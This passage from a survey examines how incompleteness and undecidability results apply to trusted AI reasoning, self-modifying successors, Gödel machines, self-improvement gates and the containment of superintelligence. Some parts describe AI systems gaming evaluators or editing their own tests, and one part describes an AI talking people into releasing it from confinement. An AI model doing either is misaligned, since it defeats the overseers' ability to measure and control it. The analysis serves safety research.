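Charlesworth removes the assumption of infallibility, but his conclusion is much weaker as a result. He points out that a rock satisfies the theorem, since it gives no output and so never chooses the true answer. A living mathematician satisfies it almost as easily, because he will answer only finitely many questions before he dies. Gödel's second alternative was that some problems lie beyond every proof the human mind can conceive, whereas Charlesworth's is only that an agent's official answer to some question is missing or wrong, perhaps because of a slip the agent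 would have corrected a minute later. His theorem therefore applies to real people, but it does not show whether they can know that a system is consistent.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

People often rely on a system without having proved that it is sound. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) ask what follows if this reliance is correct. They consider an AI system that, given an instance of a task, either answers or abstains, for example by replying "don't know". Their theorem depends on strict definitions of three terms.

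- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes. If it answers at random, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The assumption may come from a proof, from testing or from both, and it may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

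According to the theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. The proof adapts the argument from the halting problem. Let A be a system that answers questions about whether programs halt, and let q be a program that uses A as a component. When q runs, it queries A on whether q will halt. If A outputs "it does not halt", q stops at once. If A outputs anything else, or never outputs anything, q runs forever.

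1. Suppose A answers that q does not halt. Then q halts, and A has given a false answer.
2. Suppose A answers that q halts. Then q runs forever, and again A has given a false answer.
3. If A is accurate, it therefore gives neither answer. It abstains or never replies.
4. In either case q runs forever.
5. Someone who trusts A assumes that A is accurate. From this assumption and steps 1 to 4, that person can prove that q never halts.
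6. The person has solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A does not reason at human level.

Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a deadline, where the answer can be checked by running the program. The program asks A whether the program itself will halt within T steps, and halts if A answers no. Let c be the small, fixed number of steps the program takes apart from running A. If A answered no in fewer than T − c steps, the program would halt before the deadline, making the answer false. An accurate A must therefore abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. A person who trusts A can prove that the program will miss the deadline, and the proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

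The result extends to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a state that its designers have defined as harmful. Here the system must always finish and must never enter a harmful state itself. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the demand for accuracy. They allow a system to randomize its answers, as long as its probability of answering "halts" is within 0.25 of the program's probability of halting, and similarly for "does not halt". For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

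### What the person adds

The person in this proof needs no special insight into arithmetic. Steps 1 to 4 are elementary, and a machine can carry them out as easily as a person can. They show that if A is accurate, q never halts. The person can conclude that q never halts only by assuming that A is accurate.

If A made the same assumption and acted on it, A would answer that q does not halt. Then q would halt, and the assumption would be false. The person can use the assumption safely because q's behavior depends on A's answer and not on the person's. A second machine, B, is in the same position as the person. If B assumes that A is accurate, it can give the same proof and correctly answer that q never halts. If B is accurate, it must abstain on a similar program built around B, but a third machine that assumes B is accurate can answer that one.

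Panigrahy and Sharan discuss a related way around the theorem, in which engineers train a new version of A to solve the problem that the old one could not solve. They reply that the same construction produces a new problem for the new version. This is correct, and it shows that no accurate and trusted system escapes the theorem. It does not show that any of these problems is beyond all machines, and they do not claim that it does. They also say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

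The definition of human-level reasoning is also one-sided. It requires a single system to match what any person can prove about any instance, including instances built around that system's own answers. By this standard, the subject of McCullough's brain-probe experiment would not reason at human level either. If all his beliefs are true, he cannot believe the correct answer about the lamp, although a colleague who trusts him can work it out.

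The theorem also does not settle the premise that Putnam questioned. It describes what a person gains by trusting a system that deserves trust, but it assumes that trust and provides no way to tell which systems deserve it. A user might test A on a million programs, find no mistakes and conclude that A is accurate. The user's belief that q never halts is then only as secure as the evidence from those tests. A kernel would accept the proof only if somebody first added the accuracy of A as an axiom. If the user is wrong about A, it may answer that q does not halt, in which case q will halt, contrary to what the user thought he had proved.

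In his conclusion, Alexander describes families of machines in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine in the family, and also knows that the machines below it in a certain ordering are truthful. The ordering cannot descend forever, at least if the machines also know some elementary facts about computable ordinals. A machine higher in such an ordering could therefore vouch for a prover, as a person does. Alexander's machines trust the machines below them because of their axioms, but a real machine or person would need evidence, such as a consistency proof in a system that they have better reason to trust, or a long record of correct results.

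## Whether a machine can extend its own axioms and rules

A few lines of code can extend a formal system with an axiom stating that the system is consistent. If the original system is sound, the new one is also sound and, by the second incompleteness theorem, proves more. A program can then repeat the step on the new system. In his Princeton doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing examined how far this process can go. Adding the axioms proved easy, but deciding how to continue after all the finite stages was hard.

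### Turing's ordinal logics

Let T(0) be Peano arithmetic. Let T(1) be T(0) with the added axiom that T(0) is consistent, let T(2) be T(1) with the added axiom that T(1) is consistent, and so on. Each system is strictly stronger than the one before, as *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) explains. The process can continue beyond the whole numbers. Let T(ω) have all the axioms of these systems. A program can list these axioms, so T(ω) is a formal system, but it does not prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom that T(ω) is consistent gives T(ω + 1). Repeating this step gives T(ω + 2), T(ω + 3) and so on, and the axioms of all these systems can again be combined into a new one.

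To build the system at an infinite stage, a program needs a usable description of that stage, called an ordinal notation. The notation for a stage like ω + 1 identifies it as the next stage after ω. The notation for a limit such as ω is itself a program, which lists notations for an increasing series of earlier stages. Different programs can describe the same limit. For example, one might list notations for stages 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while another lists those for 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Two systems built from different notations for the same infinite stage may prove different statements.

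Turing proved a completeness theorem for statements that every number has some checkable property, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the statement that a given program never halts. For every true statement of this kind, there is some notation for ω + 1 whose system proves it. At first this seems to overcome Gödel's first theorem for this large and important class, after only one step beyond the finite stages.

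The proof relies on a trick that Goldbach's conjecture can illustrate. A program e takes a number n and checks every even number from 4 up to n. If each is the sum of two primes, e gives the ordinary notation for stage n. If e finds a counterexample, it gives the notation for the stage immediately after the limit that e itself describes. Kleene's theorem, which Alexander also used for his machine, allows a program to refer to itself in this way. Let S be the system that collects the axioms of all the stages e lists, and let S⁺ be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. The following argument takes place inside S⁺.

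1. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is false. Then e finds a counterexample and lists S⁺ among the stages that make up S.
2. S therefore contains the axiom that S is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency, so S is inconsistent.
4. But S⁺ has the axiom that S is consistent.
5. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so Goldbach's conjecture is true.

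If Goldbach's conjecture is true, e lists only the ordinary finite stages, and S⁺ is a sound system at stage ω + 1. If the conjecture is false, e does not describe a stage, S and S⁺ are both inconsistent, and the "proof" in S⁺ is worthless. To know that e is a valid notation, we would already have to know that the conjecture is true. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, describe such definitions as engineered so that we recognise the system as natural only if we know that the statement is true.

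So the theorem guarantees a suitable notation for each truth but does not help anyone find a truth they did not know. No single notation works for every truth of this kind. If one did, its formal system would be consistent and would prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts". A program could then use that system to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

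Many arithmetical statements have a more complicated form than Goldbach's conjecture. For example, to claim that there are infinitely many twin primes is to claim that for every number there is a larger pair, and no finite check on a single number can refute this. Turing conjectured that his method would also prove true statements of this kind.

The outcome depends on which axioms each stage adds. A reflection principle says that what a system proves is true, and the consistency statement is its weakest form. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Turing's definition used roughly what logicians now call local reflection, which adds the axiom "if the system proves A, then A" for each arithmetical statement A separately. Feferman showed in 1962 that Turing's conjecture is false for local reflection. He then proved it for uniform reflection, which adds axioms of the form "for every number n,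 if the system proves A(n), then A(n)". A system may prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on without proving that A holds of every number. With uniform reflection, one can infer the general statement from the general fact that every instance has a proof.

With uniform reflection, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. Feferman's proof needed no stage beyond the ordinal ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues later found exact bounds for progressions along computable orderings, which are slightly more general than Turing's notations. For example, if there are infinitely many twin primes, a progression along some ordering of length ω + 1 proves it. They also showed that some true statement of the same logical form has no proof along any ordering of length ω or less.

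These short lengths make the progression a poor measure of difficulty. If a suitably contrived description can bring in any truth of a given form at the same stage, the stage number does not indicate how much is needed to prove that truth. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore regard the existence of a bound as a negative result. But the number of stages does reflect a theory's strength when logicians use only natural notations.

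Feferman also proved that the systems along a single route through the notations can together prove every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no such route has even a Σ¹₁ definition. Such definitions may begin by requiring that some infinite set of numbers exist, and can describe sets far beyond what a machine with a halting oracle can compute. Nobody could program a computer to follow such a route, and Feferman emphasised that his theorem had limited significance for what we can know.

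### Recognising a valid notation

Turing distinguished between ingenuity and intuition in mathematical reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, working under fixed rules requires ingenuity, while accepting an extension of the rules requires intuition, especially when this means recognising that a notation is valid. A program can write down the new axioms if it is given a notation, but no program can correctly tell, for every candidate, whether it is a notation. Even a machine with an oracle for the halting problem cannot always do this.

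Turing described intuition as a source of spontaneous judgements that are often but not always correct, and he wanted a proof to show where it relied on such judgements. His distinction between intuition and ingenuity therefore describes two parts of mathematical work and leaves open whether a machine could do both.

Mathematicians have convincing reasons for accepting the usual notations for ω, ω² and the much longer ordering that Gentzen used to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, but a programmer can give a computer the same notations and reasons. People do no better than computers when a notation depends on an open problem, as e does. No mathematician can currently say whether e is valid. Someone who could always tell whether such a notation is valid could settle every question of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture, and people have shown no sign of this ability.

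Lucas could reply that people invent new notations when the old ones run out, and have good reasons for accepting at least some of them. This seems true, but Good's claim that a program can make any improvement a person can fully describe applies here too. A cautious program might move to a new stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that the notation was valid. Like Lucas's machine with a Gödelizing operator, this program would still correspond to a single formal system. To go further, either the program or a person would need a reason other than such a proof to accept a notation.

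Ammon (2016), in *Informal Physical Reasoning Processes*, argued that a physical system can escape this limit by reacting to any program it encounters. He defined a "creative system" as one that can perceive any existing program and extend that program's list of outputs by a mechanical procedure like Post's. If a Turing machine produced exactly the creative system's outputs, the system could perceive that machine and produce an additional output. He inferred that no Turing machine can model the system.

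The argument shows that nobody can list in advance the results of a process that depends on unpredictable inputs. It does not show that the process needs more than a computer because, as Ammon himself says, an ordinary computer with a camera can read a program and extend it. As with Post's recipe, the system also needs a reason to trust the program it starts from.

### Löb's theorem

A machine that could prove its own system sound would not need anyone to accept the next axiom for it. The second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of the system's consistency. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the system generally cannot even prove that one particular statement is true if the system proves it.

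By Löb's theorem, if a formal system F satisfies the conditions of the second incompleteness theorem and proves "if F proves A, then A", then F proves A. F can therefore prove that it is reliable about a statement only when it can already prove the statement. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which A is a contradiction. Since a contradiction is never true, "if F proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" means that F never proves one.

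The general theorem has a short proof.

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves A, then A".
2. Let F* be F with the negation of A as an additional axiom. F* then proves that F does not prove A.
3. F* can be inconsistent only if F proves A. This is an elementary fact that F* can establish, so F* proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, F* is inconsistent.
5. Adding the negation of A to F therefore produces a contradiction, so F proves A.

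Löb's theorem can also be used to show that certain programs will cooperate. In an open-source game, programs can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. Let A be the statement that both cooperate. If Peano arithmetic proves A, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and A is true. Peano arithmetic can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves A, and the two programs cooperate.

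Real programs can search only a limited number of proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem for a program that searches only proofs of length at most k, measured in symbols or steps. Two copies of the program still cooperate once k is large enough, so Löb's theorem remains relevant to computers despite the limit on proof length.

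### Why a machine's successor must use a weaker system

In the case of FairBot, finding the proof makes the statement true, but proving that an action is safe does not make it safe. A machine might, for example, open a valve in a chemical plant only after it has proved in F that doing so is safe. Its operators might want it to hand over control to a faster machine, but only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

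The old machine cannot work out every decision its successor will make. If it could, there would be little reason to build the successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the requirement to allow for this limit the Vingean principle, and attribute it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The old machine therefore has to reason about the successor's rule in general. Suppose the successor also acts only on proofs in F.

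1. To approve the successor, the old machine must prove in F that whenever F proves an action safe, the action is safe.
2. By Löb's theorem, F then proves that every action is safe.
3. Some actions are not safe, so F has proved something false.
4. If F is sound, the old machine therefore cannot find the proof it needs.

The same argument prevents the machine from approving an exact copy of itself. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if F is strong enough to prove that the weaker system's theorems about actions are true. For example, a machine that uses the fifth stage of a reflection progression can approve a successor that uses the fourth, because the fifth stage has the axiom that whatever the fourth proves is true. That successor can in turn approve one that uses the third. A machine that starts at stage ω can choose any finite stage for its successor, but the stages still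 run out, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

"Weaker" here refers only to what the successor's formal system can prove. The successor may still have faster hardware, better heuristics and more information about the plant. Since most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak systems, a few handovers might do no practical harm. The problem is more serious for a machine meant to improve itself indefinitely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version, in which a system must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful.

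A person who approves the successor is no better placed to prove their own reasoning sound, as Chalmers's argument about self-trust showed.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting a second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to decide only whether to accept a particular conclusion, and need not approve the second agent's future actions in advance. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that it cannot rewrite some parts of its code. Similarly, users of a proof assistant can freely replace its search programs because the kernel still checks every proof. However, the protected part never improves unless somebody outside the machine changes it.

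Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct an infinite series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. Their claim that deductive power must decline therefore applies only to the simplest design.

Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three assumptions about belief that lead to Löb's theorem when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The assumptions are that the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, believes that it holds each of its beliefs, and believes everything the logic proves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory and computer science add assumptions about the agent's accuracy or consistency, and become inconsistent when they allow such sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid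 this problem while keeping a defensible account of human-like belief. These logics protect a reasoner from contradiction but provide no evidence that its beliefs are true.

A reasoner might instead settle for high probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which computer programs are the traders. Each statement's price, between 0 and 1, serves as its probability and changes as the computation continues and more theorems appear. The method sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

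The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a set of bets certain to lose money. But this bookmaker knows every logical consequence of your beliefs, which no real reasoner does. As Demski and colleagues explain, logical induction requires only that nobody can easily exploit the probabilities. If the underlying formal system is consistent, a logical inductor gradually becomes confident that the system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even when that length increases very rapidly. It also learns to trust its own later probabilities. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorems, because the inductor can be highly confident in a statement without proving it.

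These guarantees hold only in the long run. The early probabilities can be almost anything, and the reasoner has no general way to tell when they have become reliable enough for a particular decision. The known algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Logical induction therefore explains how a machine could reasonably come to trust its own reasoning, but an engineer could not use it to approve an actual successor.

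Demski and colleagues tried to obtain such an approval for agents that maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The agents follow versions of updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. In one version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues easily proved that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects the results, because it could achieve the same behaviour by choosing the right responses. But since the single calculation fixes every response, the agent never has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

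The other version chooses one response at a time, and its theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one future response and may not lead to further modifications. The agent must also expect choosing the best later action to be worth at least as much as it estimates that action itself to be worth, although it does not yet know which action this is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They describe their theorems as sketches and have not yet adapted them to agents with limited computing time.

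*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification. Real machines may have no better option. Someone must then choose the period and the acceptable error, and the evidence will have to come from observing the successor as well as from proofs.

### How proof assistants extend themselves

Users already add new methods of proof to proof assistants, usually to save time. A long calculation may take millions of elementary steps, and a new rule could replace them with one. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed a way for users to add such rules to a proof checker. A user would first prove, within the existing system, that anything the new rule yields already has an ordinary proof. The checker could then apply the rule without constructing that proof.

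Such a rule adds no theorems if a proof really exists whenever the system proves that one does. As in Gödel's original proof, consistency alone does not ensure this, so users of an extensible checker have to assume slightly more than consistency. They do not have to accept stronger axioms, so this kind of extension increases speed but leaves the original limits in place.

John Harrison's 1995 survey *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* compared the two main approaches to extending a theorem prover. In one, which goes back to the Edinburgh LCF system of the 1970s, users can program new methods freely, but every method has to construct its theorems through the kernel's basic rules, so users have to trust only the logic and the kernel. In the other, called reflection, the system reasons about its own proofs and uses the results to justify shortcuts. Harrison distinguished logical reflection,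 which strengthens the axioms as Turing and Feferman had done, from computational reflection, which only makes existing proofs shorter or faster. He found reflection intellectually interesting, but argued that nobody had yet shown that the LCF approach was inadequate or that reflection was of much practical use.

Harrison later used HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to examine its own kernel of about 400 lines of code. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), he reported two proofs that avoid the second incompleteness theorem. In the first, he used the full logic to prove the consistency of a version without the axiom that infinite collections exist (the axiom of infinity). In the second, he proved the full logic consistent with the help of an added axiom that supplies a much larger infinite collection. He also verified a detailed model of the kernel's code,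 though the model left out the mechanisms for making definitions.

Someone who doubts higher-order logic will gain little confidence from a proof that assumes even more. Harrison's work is more useful for finding programming errors. A badly faulty kernel might in principle certify itself, but an ordinary coding mistake is unlikely to produce a false proof of exactly the right theorem. The proof depends on two assumptions from outside the system, the larger infinity and a faithful match between the model and the program that runs.

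Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar came closer to the successor problem in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They worked in HOL4, a related proof assistant, and assumed that a large cardinal exists, a kind of infinity that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove to exist. This let them construct, inside higher-order logic, a model in which all of that logic's axioms are true. HOL4 could then derive statements of the form "if higher-order logic proves A, then A". Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the proof that the logic is sound uses an assumption that the logic lacks.

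Fallenstein and Kumar then assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used it in a technique intended to verify systems that replace themselves. Their software can check every step from these assumptions to the conclusion, but neither it nor any experiment can check whether the assumptions are true. Set theorists have reasons for accepting some large cardinals. For example, nobody has found a contradiction after decades of study, and large cardinal axioms settle questions that the usual axioms leave open. A program could weigh such reasons too, but they do not prove the assumptions from weaker principles.

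### Rewriting on proof and rewriting on tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would use proofs to decide when to rewrite itself. It starts with a program for its ordinary task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its environment and the utility it should maximise. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching to the new code immediately has greater expected utility than continuing to search for something better.

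If the axioms are true, each rewrite is an improvement by the standard the designers chose. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. A faster sorting routine should present no special difficulty, since the machine can prove that it gives the same results as the old one. A new proof searcher may be harder to approve. If the machine tries to justify it by proving that everything the new searcher will prove is true, Löb's theorem prevents this unless the new searcher uses a weaker system.

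A more ordinary obstacle, according to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, is that without restrictive assumptions it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. They give the example of a coding agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool may help with one model and confuse another, and no available theory of the models predicts which will happen. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change instead of proving that it is beneficial.

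The system starts with one coding agent, which is built on a model with fixed weights and has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring those that scored well and have produced few working descendants. That agent examines its own performance logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. It keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent, because a poor design may later lead to a good one.

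Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a procedure for reviewing their own work. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version in which the original agent made all the modifications and another with no archive. Both did worse, which suggests that the gains depended on improved agents making further changes and on keeping designs that were not immediately successful. Newer models have made the scores out of date, but the comparisons are still informative about the method.

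This system lacks the Gödel machine's guarantee. An agent that scores higher on the coding tests may not write better code elsewhere or be better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues openly state their key assumption that performance on these tests indicates ability to make further improvements. Much of the system was also outside the agents' control. The agents could not retrain the model or change how the system maintained the archive and selected agents from it, and people had chosen the tests.

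Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, showed that no automatic gate, meaning a program that accepts or rejects each proposed change, can in full generality always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on this same proposal, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a replacement that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

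Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it in several ways. They show that a gate that decides partly at random cannot keep its chance of error below one third on every proposal. The problem remains even if the gate only has to pick one good proposal from a list that contains some, because the same argument applies to the program that generates the list. They checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

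A gate can avoid all wrong acceptances by rejecting everything it cannot prove, as the Gödel machine does, but it then misses improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine can find improvements that nobody could have proved in advance, but it may also keep changes that only appear to help. The theorem does not establish how often either error occurs in practice. Its example needs a proposal that can predict the gate's decision, but Moser and colleagues report that systems now routinely learn to satisfy an evaluator without achieving the intended goal.

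Moser and colleagues recovered a guarantee for finite tests. If the list of proposals is finite and each runs for at most a fixed number of steps, a program can try them all and find one with a better test score whenever one exists. They also constructed a series of changes that each raise the test score but lower the true score. For example, a one-hour test cannot detect a fault that first appears on the second day, so a series of rewrites may introduce more such faults while the test results keep improving.

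Later systems have changed how agents are selected and how much they may rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants, which is a better guide to continued improvement than the agent's own score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. A system that could also edit its own tests might raise its score by making them easier, so the tests, or at least the standard for judging them, have to stay outside its control.

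## Whether undecidability matters for real programs and real mathematics

Moser and colleagues proved their theorem about automatic gates by constructing a proposal designed to defeat the gate, and nobody writes such programs for ordinary use. Similar proofs show that no general method can certify that an AI system will keep its goal or that it will do no harm. Whether engineers should worry depends on how closely their programs resemble the ones in the proofs. Mathematicians are in a similar position, because few of the problems they study look like Gödel sentences.

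### A goal that depends on whether a program halts

Li and colleagues consider systems that run step by step forever. In their proof, a system can have the goal of outputting 0 at every step (goal 0) or 1 at every step (goal 1). The people responsible for the system have authorised goal 0. A certifier would be a program that reads the full description of any such system and always answers correctly whether it will keep goal 0 forever. To show that no certifier exists, they take any program P and input x and build a system S as follows.

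1. S starts with goal 0. At each step it carries out one more instruction of P on x.
2. As long as P has not halted, S outputs 0. Once P halts, S switches to goal 1 and outputs 1 from then on.
3. If P never halts on x, S keeps goal 0 forever. If P halts, S eventually abandons it.
4. A certifier that approved S would therefore establish that P never halts, and one that rejected S would establish that P halts.
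5. Writing S from P and x is a mechanical task, so a certifier would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Each step of S finishes promptly, so the difficulty is not that S gets stuck. The certifier reads the whole design, so it does not lack information as the monitor did in the other argument by Li and colleagues. Using several certifiers would not help, because several programs and a rule for combining their answers together form one program.

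Suppose that P searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. S keeps its goal forever if and only if the conjecture is true, so certifying S would settle a problem that has been open since 1742. But an engineer who found such a routine in a product could delete it. The theorem matters in practice only if useful systems contain similar dependencies that engineers cannot recognise or remove.

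### Claims about containment

The best-known claim of this kind is about machines far more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They grant that harm has already been defined exactly, but the controller still has to determine whether a program will do harm when given a description of the state of the world. For any program T and input I, they construct another program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful procedure. This program does harm exactly if T halts, so a test for harm would solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute how to contain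 it.

Alfonseca and colleagues' definition rules out both letting a harmful action through and stopping a harmless one. A controller that blocks everything never lets a harmful action through, though they point out that complete isolation would forgo the machine's benefits. Their proof therefore does not exclude a controller that stops every harmful action and some harmless ones, so the paper's title is stronger than the proof supports.

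Alfonseca and colleagues also reject the suggestion that designers could restrict themselves to programs simple enough to verify. They argue that a superintelligent machine would be written in a language that can express any program, and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because programmers can write verifiable programs in such a language. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel written in C, for example. The point about input is more serious, since nobody can list in advance the situations a machine would meet in dealing with epidemics or poverty. However, that is a problem of describing the world, and it would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

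*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) raises a different objection. Alfonseca and colleagues had used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could reliably tell whether a machine was superintelligent. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, but some traits depend on how the program computes it. For example, one program might write a secret into its memory and then erase it, while another with the same outputs never does so. Somebody watching the memory could learn the secret from the first program, so Fox counts only the second as contained. Speed can also matter, since a self-driving bus with a second to avoid a crash is no use if it takes a minute to find the right manoeuvre. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem does not settle whether intelligence, containment or morality is decidable.

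Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the reduction that Alfonseca and colleagues gave for harm does not depend on it. A similar reduction may work for containment as Fox defines it. Suppose a machine simulates a program, using a code that never spells out the secret, and prints the secret if the program halts. If such a code is available, the machine is contained exactly when the program never halts. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI system confined to a text chat, persuaded people to release him in three of five experiments. They are evidence about how persuadable people are, not about decidability.

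*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* claims that the theorems of Gödel and Turing make any sufficiently powerful AI model unpredictable. This does not follow, because an undecidable class can have many members whose behaviour is easy to predict.

### Verifiers that abstain or stop at a time limit

All these proofs are about a test that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A test that meets any two of these requirements may be possible.

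A verifier that may answer "don't know" could examine S by running P for an hour while searching for a proof that P never halts. If P halts, the verifier reports that S will change its goal. If it finds a proof in a sound system, it reports that S will keep its goal. Otherwise it abstains, as it probably would if P were searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. This verifier is never wrong, but the same is true of a verifier that always abstains, so its value depends on how often it can answer for programs people want to use. The theorems do not determine how often that is.

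A verifier could also check a system's behavior only over a fixed period. Li and colleagues note that simulation is enough to check whether a system like S keeps its goal for any given number of steps. However, their systems run in a fixed environment, and a system that receives inputs from the world may behave differently for each possible sequence of inputs. Even with only one yes-or-no input per step, there are about a million possible sequences for 20 steps, and more for 300 steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. A verifier must then find a proof that covers many sequences at once, which is much easier if the designers planned for it.

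### Machines designed to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that designers should build alignment into a system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. They assume a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. But designers can start with components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. They can build infinitely many different models this way.

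Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), gives the example of an ordinary neural network, which always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. If its input is L bits long, a program can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and submit each output to the judge. Alignment in this sense is decidable, but checking every input is rarely practical. Even a black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, about 18 quintillion. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing every rejected output with a standard acceptable one. The combined system always satisfies the judge, though some of its answers may be useless.

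Putting a model in a loop can remove the guarantee of halting. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates an end marker, which it might never do, so developers set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, so it needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could examine individually.

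Engineers often object that real computers have finite memory, so the theorems don't apply to them. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state, and so it will never halt. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer. But one megabit of memory allows 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with about 300,000 digits, and no computer could run for that many steps, so this is little help to an engineer.

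The halting requirement achieves less than the paper's title suggests. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has halted by then and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever outputs 1 depends on whether P halts, which is undecidable in general. The exhaustive test for neural networks works because they always halt and their inputs have a fixed length. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the same methods could produce one that is provably misaligned.

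Filtering the outputs is more practical, but its reliability depends on the judge that checks them. The judge may only have to look for forbidden content in a poem, but for a computer program it has to determine what the program would do, and Rice's theorem applies again. To avoid ever approving a harmful program, the judge has to reject some harmless ones.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

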